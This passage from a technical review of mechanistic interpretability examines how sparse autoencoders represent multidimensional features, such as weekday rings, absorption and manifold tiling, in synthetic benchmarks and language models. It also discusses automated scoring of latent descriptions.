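Decoder clustering would probably misclassify these latents as a two-dimensional feature. The composed latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 links all three into one cluster of rank 2. Of Engels and colleagues' indices, only the mixture index reveals the error. The cluster's reconstructions fall on three points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with a separability index of 0.50 bits. Independent features should score zero, but the procedure skips inputs on which no latent in the cluster fires, and in the remaining inputs one feature must be present whenever the other is absent. The mixture index is 89%, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on one line and account for eight-ninths of the inputs. The evenly spaced weekday ring has a separability index of 1.95 bits and a mixture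 index of 29%.

Hierarchical features cause a different problem called absorption, which Chanin and colleagues reproduced with artificial features. Suppose the parent feature is "animal", the child feature is "dog", and both have strength 1. An SAE that represents them correctly has two perpendicular latents, and the dog latent fires only when the animal latent does. In an SAE with absorption, the dog latent points along the diagonal between the two feature directions, with a cosine of 0.71 to the animal latent, and the two latents never fire together.

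The same two features can therefore produce latents that always fire together or latents that never do, depending on whether the SAE has made an error. Neither pattern is evidence of a two-dimensional feature. The absorbed pair is especially misleading because, like the Monday and Tuesday latents on a shattered ring, its latents point in similar directions and never fire together. The decoded points are more informative than any of these signals. Both SAEs place animals at (1, 0) and dogs at (1, 1), so only one coordinate varies.

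Using the same directions for the encoder and decoder removed composed latents and absorption in toy models with at least as many latents as features. The errors came back when an SAE had five latents for 20 features. The latents for two child features each included part of a parent feature that had no latent. Each also included a negative part of the other child, which kept the learned directions perpendicular, so a perpendicular dictionary isn't necessarily correct. A language model probably has more features than its SAE has latents, so this case is more realistic. But these toy models had only a handful of latents, and they show only that the errors can happen.

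### Eight shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues built a larger test from 48 shapes of eight kinds: circles, spheres, tori (the surface of a ring doughnut), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each kind came in six variants, such as circles of different radii. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding together one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They centred every shape and scaled it to the same average size, because otherwise a large Swiss roll would have dominated the loss and the SAE could have treated a small circle as noise.

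They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, once for each of nine values of L0 from 3 to 25. To score capture, they

1. collected the inputs that contained a given shape;
2. picked *n* decoder directions to fit the shape's true contribution, with the same greedy selection that they use on language models;
3. set all other latents to zero and decoded;
4. measured the share of the variation in the shape's true contribution that this partial reconstruction explained.

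The fourth step is possible only with synthetic data, because it requires separating the shape's contribution from everything else in the activation. They repeated this step for values of *n* up to two more than the shape's ambient dimension. The extra latents matter because TopK strengths are almost always positive, so two perpendicular latents explain only half the variation of a centred circle.

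Capture was best at an L0 near 4 and got worse in both directions. Each input contains four shapes, so this L0 leaves about one active latent per shape, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. A circle needs two active latents at almost every point, and the 48 shapes have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so capturing all four shapes in an input would take 10 or 11 active latents. The peak therefore shows the L0 at which a small set of latents explained the most, and most shapes were probably not fully captured there. At a higher L0, the SAE spreads the same contribution over more latents, so any small set of them explains less.

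Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes as L0 increases. When L0 is very low, the SAE shatters the shapes, and unrelated shapes share latents. It captures the shapes at intermediate values and dilutes them at high values. They track this change with support size and receptive field spread. Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of a shape's points. Receptive field spread is the average distance between the points on which a latent fires, divided by the average distance between all points on the shape. On a circle, a latent that fires on one-seventh of the points has a spread of 0.23, and one that fires on half of them has a spread of 0.73.

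The 10% rule excludes stray activity, but it also hides fine tiling. If a circle were divided among 20 latents that each covered 5% of it, its support size would be zero. The two quantities together are therefore better at separating capture from dilution than at detecting a shape split into many small pieces.

They also tested whether the Ising couplings could recover the shapes from the codes alone. The strongly coupled blocks of latents matched the true division into shapes, and decoding each block reproduced the geometry of all eight kinds. The blocks were clearest at an L0 of about 8 to 16, where an SAE has enough active latents for all the dimensions in an input. Below this range, latents shared by several shapes blur the blocks, and above it each shape's block breaks into fragments. The best L0 for finding the groups is therefore different from the best L0 for measuring capture with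 a few latents.

### Features with more dimensions than active latents

Dalili and Mahdavi ran a simpler test of splitting, with one circle, sphere or helix in a 64-dimensional space and 5% noise. They compared a SASA model, which activated one block of four coordinates, with ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, all with a width of 256. A single SASA block responded across each entire shape, while the SAEs divided the shapes into local regions, with each latent active on only part of the circle or helix.

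This result goes beyond their theorems. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had four active latents and no L1 penalty, so neither the covering argument nor the L1 argument explains why they split the circle. They probably did so because nothing in their training favoured capture. With 256 latents for one shape, many arrangements reconstruct the circle almost perfectly, but very few of them use the same two or three latents throughout.

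Dalili and Mahdavi's second experiment removed most of this spare capacity. Each activation was the sum of four of 256 features in a 768-dimensional space, plus a little noise. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions, appeared equally often, and had the same average squared length. The dictionaries had 4,096 decoder columns, or 16 per feature. To measure splitting in a TopK SAE, they projected each latent's contribution onto a feature's true subspace and counted the latents that made up 90% of the total squared length. They repeated this with L0 at 64 and at 32.

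| Feature dimension | TopK latents per feature, L0 = 64 | TopK latents per feature, L0 = 32 | Variance explained by TopK, L0 = 32 | Variance explained by SASA, L0 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 47.1% | 83.0% |

At an L0 of 64, the SAE used almost exactly two latents per dimension, as we would expect if it learned a set of axes for each feature, with one latent for each direction along an axis. This L0 was high enough for even the most demanding input, which contains four 16-dimensional features and needs 64 active latents. Halving L0 left eight active latents per feature in the input on average. The number of latents the SAE used for each 16-dimensional feature then rose from 31.8 to 646.8, while the number for each four-dimensional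 feature stayed near 8.

The SAE reconstructed the 16-dimensional features worse because an active latent reduces the loss least when it represents them. All the features have the same average squared length, so one latent recovers all of a one-dimensional feature but only about a sixteenth of a 16-dimensional one. When few latents can be active, the SAE lowers its loss most by reconstructing the lower-dimensional features first. The explained variance for 16-dimensional features fell from 92.6% to 47.1%, so the SAE mostly stopped reconstructing them instead of using the extra latents to tile them accurately.

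The count of 646.8 may also overstate how many latents were devoted to the feature. If the subspaces are random, a 16-dimensional one contains about 2% of the squared length of any unrelated contribution, so the other three features in an input together add about 6% as much squared length to the subspace as the feature itself. When the SAE recovers 92.6% of the feature, this leakage fits within the 10% that the count leaves out. When it recovers 47.1%, the leakage makes up about 12% of the total, so the count has to include some of the tiny contributions of hundreds of unrelated latents. This may partly explain the sudden jump between 12 and 16 dimensions.

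With the same L0 of 32, SASA was clearly better than the SAE only on the features with the most dimensions. It used about two blocks of eight coordinates for a 16-dimensional feature and explained 83.0% of its variance. The SAE did better on features of 1, 4 and 12 dimensions. SASA has to activate eight coordinates even for a feature that needs one, and a 12-dimensional feature takes two of SASA's four active blocks. The experiment gives no evidence that a feature the size of the weekday ring splits when many other features compete for latents.

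### Whether common shapes crowd out rare features

If an SAE has spare latents and a shape to tile, each latent it spends on the shape is one that it can't spend on something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocation. Feature *i* appears on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on the feature when the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents. If each latent serves only one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the expected loss is

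$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *N* is the width of the SAE. Michaud and colleagues note that absorption violates the first assumption and that real features aren't perpendicular, and accept both for simplicity.

The simplest case is a feature that is either absent or present at strength 1. Its loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one, and more latents don't reduce it further, so the best SAE assigns one latent to each of the *N* most common features. If frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from features without a latent falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which matches the power laws that researchers observe when they scale up real SAEs.

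Now suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls slowly as the SAE tiles it more finely, with $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, one more latent has to lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, so $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every feature, and

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If β is greater than α, the exponent is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so latents spread over the long tail of rare features, and the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width. If β is less than α, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE is, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the most common feature takes about 30% of the latents, and an SAE ten times as wide finds about 5.4 times as many features.

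A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was either present or absent. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold. A β of about 0.1 gives these numbers.

Whether this happens to real SAEs depends on β, so Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on single shapes to see how the loss fell as they added latents. On a circle, it kept falling slightly, then levelled off after dozens of latents. On some other shapes, it had not levelled off after thousands.

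Geometry suggests why β differs between shapes. If *n* latents cover a shape with *m* intrinsic dimensions, the gaps between them shrink as $n^{-1/m}$, and under an L1 penalty the loss above its minimum shrinks roughly as the square of the gap. So β is about 2/*m*, which is 2 for a circle and falls below an α of 0.5 only for shapes with more than four intrinsic dimensions. On this estimate, a weekday ring could occupy dozens of latents but would never take up most of the latents in a large SAE, whereas a common feature with many dimensions might.

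The tiling also depended on all the points being the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs didn't tile the shapes, and the loss levelled off early. They call this arguably their most important observation. A likely explanation is the limits of a ReLU encoder. A ReLU latent is active wherever a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, which in a plane means everywhere on one side of a straight line. If that side includes a point at distance 0.5, it also includes at least 151 degrees of the circle at distance 2, so no ReLU latent can cover a narrow wedge at every distance.

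A TopK SAE doesn't have this limit, because it compares latents with one another, and scaling an activation mostly leaves their order unchanged. So the result for ReLU SAEs may not carry over to the TopK designs that are now common. It still suggests measuring how much a real feature's length varies before assuming that SAEs tile it. In Engels and colleagues' weekday cluster, the first principal component mostly tracked how strongly the latents fired, which hints that length does vary in real features.

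Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. If feature frequencies followed the same pattern as word frequencies, which fall roughly as 1/*i*, α would be close to zero and almost any β would avoid the problem. Heavy tiling should also be visible in the decoder, since 24 latents evenly spaced on a circle have a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours. They compared nearest-neighbour cosines in SAEs for language and vision models and found some differences, but the results were inconclusive.

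### What the experimenter chooses

The experimenters built all of these datasets by adding features together. Recovering the features shows that a method would work on language models if they also add features together. Bhalla and colleagues explicitly don't claim that real networks do this.

Independent features make groups easier to find, and the shapes in Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark are nearly independent. Each shape appears on 8.3% of inputs, and on 6.4% of the inputs that contain any given other shape. Latents that fire together more often than chance therefore almost always belong to the same shape. The benchmark has no shared topics for the Ising model to correct for, so simple co-occurrence counts might have worked as well. A harder test would include separate shapes that often appear together, as weekdays and months do in dates.

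The choice of sparsity also influences what the SAE learns. Each input in Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark contains exactly four shapes, so researchers can compare L0 with the number of dimensions present. In a language model, the number of features on each token is unknown and varies. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an L0 of 64 is higher or lower than needed, although Dalili and Mahdavi's experiment suggests that the difference determines whether large features split.

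The benchmark is also not very crowded, since its 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total and 128 are available. They barely meet the usual condition for superposition, if at all. The shapes are equally common and equally large, and the noise is negligible. Dalili and Mahdavi's second experiment is more crowded, but its features are also equally common. Michaud and colleagues vary the frequencies, but they calculate the best allocation of latents instead of training an SAE on the mixture. None of these experiments combines crowding, unequal frequencies and correlated features in one trained SAE.

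Finally, no model uses the synthetic activations. An experimenter can check whether a group of latents spans the right circle, but can't change the circle and measure the effect on a model's output, so the experiments can't show whether a network computes with the circle as one unit.

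## Observations of latent groups in language models

### Rings of days, months and years

Engels and colleagues found three rings in layer 7 of GPT-2 small by clustering the decoder directions of an SAE with about 25,000 latents. One ring holds the days of the week, one the months, and one the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where the SAE has 65,536 latents, they again found rings for the days and months, but not for the years. The shapes are closer to cones than to flat rings, because tokens that activate the latents more strongly lie further from the centre.

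In both models the days bunch at seven corners, with almost nothing between them. In the Mistral clusters, however, tokens for "weekend" lie between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. A position between two named days or months can therefore carry meaning that seven or twelve separate labels would not capture.

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto a plane fitted to the day names alone. The early versions shifted towards Monday and the late ones towards Wednesday. This is evidence that the model represents points between the days on the ring, but not that any group of latents does, because the plane came from the principal components of the activations and not from an SAE.

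Engels and colleagues picked out the rings by eye. Four principal components give six pairs of axes per cluster, so the GPT-2 search alone had up to 3,000 plots to look through. A ring-like shape could appear by chance in that many plots, but a ring of months in calendar order almost certainly couldn't, because there are nearly 20 million ways to arrange twelve months around a circle, even ignoring where it starts and which way it runs.

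The search is much weaker evidence of how common such shapes are. It found three striking clusters among 500 in GPT-2 small and two among about 2,000 in Mistral. Engels and colleagues give four possible reasons for the low yield: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss some of these features, or few may exist.

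A model may also have a ring in its activations that it doesn't compute with. Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 small has the rings, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, while random guessing would average 7 and 12. Its rings must therefore exist for some other reason. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, so it may use its rings for this task, though only interventions can show whether it does.

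### How many latents fire in groups

Searching for rings finds only shapes that someone recognises. Clarke and colleagues asked more broadly how independent latents are. For each pair, they compared how often both latents fire on the same token with the rate expected under independence, which is the product of their separate firing rates. They did this for layer 8 of GPT-2 small at seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 latents, and for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at several widths and L0s.

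They concluded that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters that fire together more often than chance predicts. However, many pairs of latents shared fewer tokens than they would if they were independent, and some shared more.

As SAE width grew, pairs of latents fired together less often, and pairs that did so more often than chance became rarer. Clusters also became smaller, and the share of latents in clusters fell and then levelled off. In Gemma-2-2b, clusters shrank as L0 fell at a fixed width. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because they think clustering occurs mostly in small SAEs with coarse latents, and that widening the SAE makes more latents interpretable on their own.

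The cluster sizes are weaker evidence for this than the comparison with chance, because they depend on the limit of 200 latents per cluster. That limit is 26% of the latents in the smallest SAE and 0.4% in the largest, so it isn't equally strict for both.

### Latents that combine

Clarke and colleagues divide the clusters they could interpret into cases of composition, where each active latent contributes part of the meaning, and cases of ambiguity, where the latents stand for rival readings of a word. Their main example of composition comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 80 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The cluster fires on the token "of" in phrases about quantity. One latent, the hub, is active in every case, and the others modify it:

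| Active with the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| No other latent | "one of our most popular packages" |
| "One of *n*" latent | "one of five members" |
| "Some of" latent | "some of the youngsters" |
| "All of" latent | "all of them" |
| "Some of" and "all of" latents | "most of the state's power grid" |
| "One of *n*" and "all of" latents | "each of the four datasets" |

The phrase tends to be one like "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and one like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. The mixtures shift fairly smoothly between the two.

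The hub shows why the other latents matter when interpreting a single one. Alone, it looks like a latent for "one of", but it also fires on "all of", so "one of" is the right reading only when the other latents are inactive. However, as Clarke and colleagues point out, a reader who knows the labels can predict the combinations. The group is needed to see that the latents mix, but it adds little to the interpretation of each one.

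"Most of" is also an odd case of composition, because it lies between "some of" and "all of" on a scale, much as an afternoon lies between two days on a ring, instead of being both at once, as a red circle is both red and a circle. The two latents may therefore coarsely tile a single quantity and overlap in the middle. In an SAE for the same layer with an L0 of 22, the same phrases produced a cluster of five latents with much more distinct categories, which supports the idea that the SAE's settings determine how much mixing occurs. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in layer 18, so the pattern isn't confined to one layer.

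The weekday cluster is a clearer case of composition. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, an SAE with 24,576 latents has a cluster of eight weekday latents. Seven each fire on one day. The eighth, the hub, fires together with any of the seven, at about equal strength, when the token has no space before it. GPT-2 treats "Friday" and " Friday" as different tokens, and the hub distinguishes them. The hub can look like another Tuesday latent because most of the tokens that activate it strongly are Tuesdays.

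The cluster uses eight latents, whereas separate latents for every combination of day and spacing would take 14, but tokens without a space activate a second latent. Clarke and colleagues found the same arrangement for months, and similar hubs in the same layer that separate "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, "-ist" from "-ism", and "German" from "Germans".

This cluster is the researchers' best evidence that a group can be necessary for interpretation, since they think the hub's role wouldn't be apparent from examining it alone. But that depends on how one examines it. Labels usually come from the texts that activate a latent most strongly, and those were misleading here. Someone who looked at the hub's weaker activations would presumably have noticed that it fires on every day of the week, but only without a space. That fully describes the hub as a single latent, so although the cluster helped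 the researchers see where to look, the explanation doesn't need a subspace.

Clarke and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the latent strengths in this cluster and found the days in order around a ring, as Engels and colleagues had. The plot shows several concentric rings. The middle one contains tokens without a space, the outer and inner ones contain tokens with a space, and the innermost also seems to contain abbreviations such as " Mon". But if each day latent fired only on its own day, as they describe, the latent strengths would not show which days are adjacent. The calendar order therefore suggests that the latents also fire weakly on neighbouring days, or that the order arose by chance, which would happen in about one in 360 arrangements.

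### Latents that separate readings of a word

The main example of ambiguity is a cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, from an SAE with 24,576 latents. They fire mostly on the word "how", and Clarke and colleagues find three uses at the extremes of the plot:

- degree, as in "it shows just how difficult this issue is";
- manner, as in "guidelines on how doctors can ethically use";
- a question about a state or event, as in "How did you guys meet?".

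The degree and question uses of "how" each have one main latent, while the manner use activates two. Examples that fall between uses split their activity between the latents for the nearest uses, and the other latents in the cluster fire weakly. Readers also find these examples harder to classify. For instance, "How I train you" could begin a question or be part of a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture of activations may measure the model's uncertainty about which reading applies.

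GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations on "how" can differ between uses only because of the earlier text, such as a "just" or a full stop before it. A person who decides that "How did you guys meet?" is clearly a question also uses the words after "how". The ambiguity a reader sees in the whole sentence therefore differs from the ambiguity at that token in the model. This doesn't rule out the uncertainty reading and may even support it, since a mixture of latents could reflect which kinds of word are likely to come next. Testing this would require comparing the mixture with the model's next-token predictions, which the cluster plots alone don't do.

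A cluster of latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b distinguishes uses of the possessive apostrophe by the type of possessor. One latent is most active when the possessor is a thing, as in "the result's significance", another when it is a named person or group, as in "Fisher's exact test", and a third when it is a generic person or group of people, as in "the sellers' promise". For any two of these latents, the activation of one falls roughly linearly as the other's rises.

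The triangle in the plot is weak evidence by itself. Three latents that usually fire one at a time place their points along three perpendicular axes, and principal components show these axes as a triangle or a three-pointed star, even if the latents represent unrelated things. Points between the corners are stronger evidence if their texts really are intermediate. Clarke and colleagues judged this by reading examples, and they also selected the clusters for it. In Gemma-2-2b, they looked for interpretable cases among clusters of five to seven latents, and they describe the search as non-exhaustive. They also found that Gemma's clusters were generally less interpretable than GPT-2's, and that the most active latents in the region of a Gemma cluster were less likely to belong to the cluster.

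### Missing members and families

Some groups leave out a latent that a reader would expect. For example, the number-word cluster in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b leaves out "one". The cluster responds to "two" but not to "2", and the activation strengths of two of its latents track the size of the number, rather than each latent representing a single number. Clarke and colleagues found no other cluster in that layer that separated the numbers more cleanly.

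The months cluster in GPT-2 small has a similar gap. It has no latent for May, although the SAE does contain one, which is isolated from every other latent. The latents for "one" and "May" might sit apart because both words have common uses outside their series, as in "one of them" and the verb "may", but Clarke and colleagues propose absorption for the number words and don't know whether the cause lies in the SAE or the language model. Whatever the cause, someone who treated a cluster like these as the unit would get an incomplete concept, and would have to know the series already to notice.

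Latents for ordinal words can have the opposite problem of seeming redundant. In layer 21 of Gemma-2-2b, three latents in one cluster fire most strongly on "first". Clarke and colleagues compared them on prompts with equal numbers of each ordinal from "zeroth" to "tenth". One favoured "first", but the other two fired about equally on all the ordinals. Ordinals up to about "fourth" had fairly specific latents, while higher ones shared a latent whose strength varied. Here, too, comparing the latents corrected labels based on top examples.

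O'Neill and colleagues describe another kind of group, the feature family, which has a broad parent latent and narrower children. They found these families in OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole text, not an activation inside a language model.

A hierarchy like this doesn't require a curved shape. Suppose the parent and its children have perpendicular decoder directions, and each child is off whenever its topic is absent. Then a given child's coordinate is exactly zero on most abstracts in the family. The family is therefore a mixture by Engels and colleagues' definition, like a set of dog breeds with one direction each, and it is reducible however many latents it has. A clustering procedure can return both a ring of weekdays and a family of topics as tightly connected groups, but only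 the ring needs a subspace to describe it, because a list of labels and the links between them fully describes the family.

### Shapes spread over many latents

Bhalla and colleagues worked in the other direction, first using labelled examples to find shapes in the activations and then asking how SAEs represent them. They wrote template sentences in which one concept varies, such as a temperature or an age, and plotted the principal components of the activations in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The concepts formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. Colours, for instance, lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl and lightness also varying.

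They then trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the dimension of the activations, and L0s of 64, 128 or 256. They kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, so the results are unlikely to be due to poor reconstruction.

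Bhalla and colleagues found no compact capture in any of these cases. They used the same greedy selection as in their synthetic benchmark and measured how much of each shape the chosen latents could rebuild. The share kept rising well past the number of latents that the shape's ambient dimension would require before levelling off. A few principal components were enough to describe the same shapes. As latents were added, the reconstruction approximated each shape in straight pieces, with each latent covering its own patch.

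The measurement behind the claim that SAEs dilute shapes has two limits. Picking the best latent at each step may not find the best set of a given size, so the search could have missed a smaller set that works. The curve also averages over shapes and SAE designs, which could hide a shape that one design captured well. Neither limit seems likely to overturn the result, since the shortfall is large and appears in several designs, but the claim describes the typical case.

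Years are the most detailed example. For each SAE, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the strength of the ten most active latents against the year. The responses were smooth and overlapped, and each latent responded most strongly to particular values. Some latents tracked the decade and others the final digit, so a latent for 7 would respond to 1967, 1977 and 1987.

The latents for final digits look more like composition than the usual tiling, in which each latent covers one stretch. Ten latents for decades and ten for final digits can identify every year in a century with two active at a time, while one latent per year would require a hundred. Tokenization may also provide a simpler explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and then "7". If the activations came from the last piece, a latent that fires every ten years may largely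 be detecting the token "7".

For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the space spanned by the top three principal components, ran them through each SAE, and coloured each point by its most active latent. This divided the space into regions, roughly one per day. In TopK SAEs the regions fanned out by angle, while in SAEs with an L1 penalty they had straight boundaries, as expected from the geometry of the two encoders.

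A map of the most active latent will always divide the space into separate regions, even if ten latents are active at every point, so it can't distinguish shattering from dilution. The evidence for dilution comes from the number of latents needed to rebuild the shapes.

The unlabelled search with Ising couplings, on a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 64, recovered the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one new group, which seems to represent epistemic uncertainty in scientific writing, ranging from precise results to ones with large measurement error. No single latent's label would describe that range. Bhalla and colleagues offer the group as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. Its interpretation is still a hypothesis, since it comes from reading the texts along the shape.

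### Triangles and character counts

Levinson found 13 triangles and tetrahedra in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. To identify what they represent, an AI model labelled the texts near each corner in 20 independent rounds. The labels concern style and grammar more than subject matter. One triangle seems to separate instructions, promotional text and metadata, and others separate simple from complex syntax or content words from function words. Confidence in the labels was rated high for only one of the 13 shapes, medium for seven and low for five.

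The clusters that were easiest to describe did not have the most informative shapes. In the cluster with the high rating, position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single latent did for at most 4% of the tokens tested. The cluster with the strongest advantage, which has 26 latents, had a low rating. Levinson suggests it may represent something real that is hard to name, or may combine several overlapping distinctions. None of the three random sets used as controls shows an advantage over the best single latent in the listed results, although one caption mentions a random set that passed.

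A cluster of six latents for grammatical person seems to form a triangle, with corners for first, second and third person. But 8,258 of the 10,536 examples near a corner lie near the supposed second-person corner, and a separate AI model could barely recognise second-person text among them. Levinson thinks this corner is a common default state. If so, the triangle suggests more structure than there is, because only the edge between first and third person is meaningful, and a line needs only one direction.

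In all 13 clusters, the model's next-token predictions differed more between corners than within them, as they should if the corners mean different things. The same was true of all three random sets, so this difference is weak evidence of structure. Any group of latents that fire on different texts will probably show it.

Levinson cites *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) as a case in which a model represents character counts on curved manifolds. Clarke and colleagues found a group of latents that may do something similar. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, five latents fire inside the short random strings at the end of social media links, mostly on tokens of one or two characters. Four of them are active over different sections of the string, so their combination gives a rough position. The fifth responds mainly to lower-case letters.

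The latents and a curve could describe the same count, with the latents as overlapping patches along the curve. Five latents used as separate labels could distinguish about five positions in a string of ten characters, while their relative strengths could give the position more precisely. Clarke and colleagues propose training classifiers to measure how accurately the strengths recover the position, which would show whether they carry more information than the labels. They also suggest that a larger SAE might give every position its own latent, in which case the combination of latents would reflect the SAE's size and not how the model counts.

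### Why fewer shared tokens need not mean independence

Clarke and colleagues found that latents fire together less often in wider SAEs and took this as a sign that the latents become more independent. Bhalla and colleagues found shapes spread over groups of latents in SAEs that are mostly wider than the ones Clarke and colleagues used. The two findings are compatible, because latents that tile a shape also rarely fire together.

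Part of the trend follows from the growing number of possible pairs. If about 30 latents are active on each token, there are 435 active pairs per token. An SAE with 768 latents has about 295,000 possible pairs, and one with 49,152 has 1.2 billion. The average pair in the wide SAE therefore fires together about 4,100 times less often, whatever the latents represent. Co-occurrence rates are informative only when compared with chance, and a fall in the number of pairs above chance does not show how the number below chance changed.

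The ring of weekdays shows how those pairs can stop sharing tokens in a wider SAE. Suppose that a narrow SAE represents the ring with three latents, spaced 120 degrees apart, one of which points at Monday. Monday activates one latent and every other day activates two, so each pair has a Jaccard score of about 0.3 among weekday tokens. If a wider SAE gives each day its own latent, every score falls to zero, and shared tokens no longer identify the latents as a group.

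The latents still aren't independent. If the Monday latent is on for a weekday token, the other six must be off. Total correlation measures this dependence as the sum of the latents' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only if they are independent. Widening the SAE removed all the overlap, but it raised the total correlation among weekday tokens from 0.88 bits for the three latents to 1.33 bits for the seven.

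This dependence is very hard to detect in general text, where rare latents would seldom overlap even if they were independent. In the sample that Clarke and colleagues used, the average latent would fire on 1,250 tokens in the widest SAE and on 80,000 in the narrowest. Two independent latents would share fewer than one token in the widest SAE and more than 3,000 in the narrowest, so a pair that never overlapped would stand out only in the narrowest. Latents in wide SAEs could therefore look more independent partly because the same sample has less power to detect latents that exclude each other.

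Clarke and colleagues expect clusters of latents that come from composition to disappear in wider SAEs, while clusters that come from ambiguity might grow. A small SAE might have one latent for "red" and one for "circle", which fire together on red circles, while a larger SAE could represent red circles with a single latent. For an ambiguous word, a larger SAE might learn latents for more of the word's readings, and several of them would fire on an unclear use. It could also learn separate latents for the ambiguous cases, but it would then lose the graded mixture of readings.

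One could check this directly with the seven GPT-2 SAEs by following the weekday ring from 768 latents to 49,152 and measuring, on text with many dates, how often its latents fire together and how strongly they exclude each other. If the latents stop firing together while their mutual exclusion grows, the ring has shattered. If both kinds of dependence weaken even among weekday tokens, the case for treating the latents individually becomes much stronger.

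## Tests of explanation and prediction

Researchers interpreted most of the groups described so far by reading examples and plots, so it is hard to say how much more a group explained than its individual latents did. Automated tests make this comparison quantitative. Some measure how well a written description predicts when a unit fires, and others measure how well the unit's code predicts which concept is in the text.

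### Scoring a written description

*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores each latent in two phases. First, GPT-4o mini reads texts that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of the latent. A judge model then gets the description and a set of new, unmarked texts and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

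According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a latent's description is based on 15 excerpts of 21 tokens each. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five are sampled at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. These five matter for latents like the weekday hub in GPT-2 small, whose strongest examples are mostly Tuesdays. The judge then sees 14 new excerpts, four that activate the latent and ten of random text.

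A judge that always answered "none" would be right on 10 of the 14 excerpts, or 71%, so a score of 86% is only about halfway between this baseline and a perfect score. The random excerpts are also easy to rule out, even with a description that is too broad. A latent that fires only on "Spain" would probably score nearly as well with the description "names of European countries", because few random excerpts mention any European country.

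*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) scores latents without a written description. A judge sees five texts and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the latent, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The study used this test on single latents, but it would also suit groups, because the texts that activate a group may clearly belong together yet be hard to summarize in a sentence.

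### Reducing a group to its norm

The *SAEBench* method needs one activation value per unit, but a group has several coordinates, so Dalili and Mahdavi use the length (norm) of the group's contribution to the reconstruction. On the weekday ring, this length is the same for every day, so the description "names of weekdays" would predict it perfectly and score 100%, although it doesn't explain how the group distinguishes Monday from Tuesday. The score shows whether a group has one recognisable topic, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the coordinates, which are the main reason for having a group.

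The norm can also make a group look worse than it is. In the GPT-2 SASA model, blocks of six coordinates switch on and off together, and one such group responds to days, months, years and seasons. These four categories occupy distinct regions of the group's six-dimensional code, but the norm does not distinguish them. If the strongest examples were mostly months, a description based on them might leave out the other three categories.

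SASA scored 83.2% on this test, and the three standard SAE designs scored between 86.3% and 88.4%. Over 14 excerpts, the judge made about 2.4 mistakes per SASA group and 1.6 to 1.9 per latent. Always answering "none" would produce four mistakes. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group holding several related values is harder to capture in one description. A higher average firing rate can't be the reason, since groups and latents both fire 0.49% of the time on average (20 of 4,096 groups and 120 of 24,576 latents).

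### The matched comparison on GPT-2

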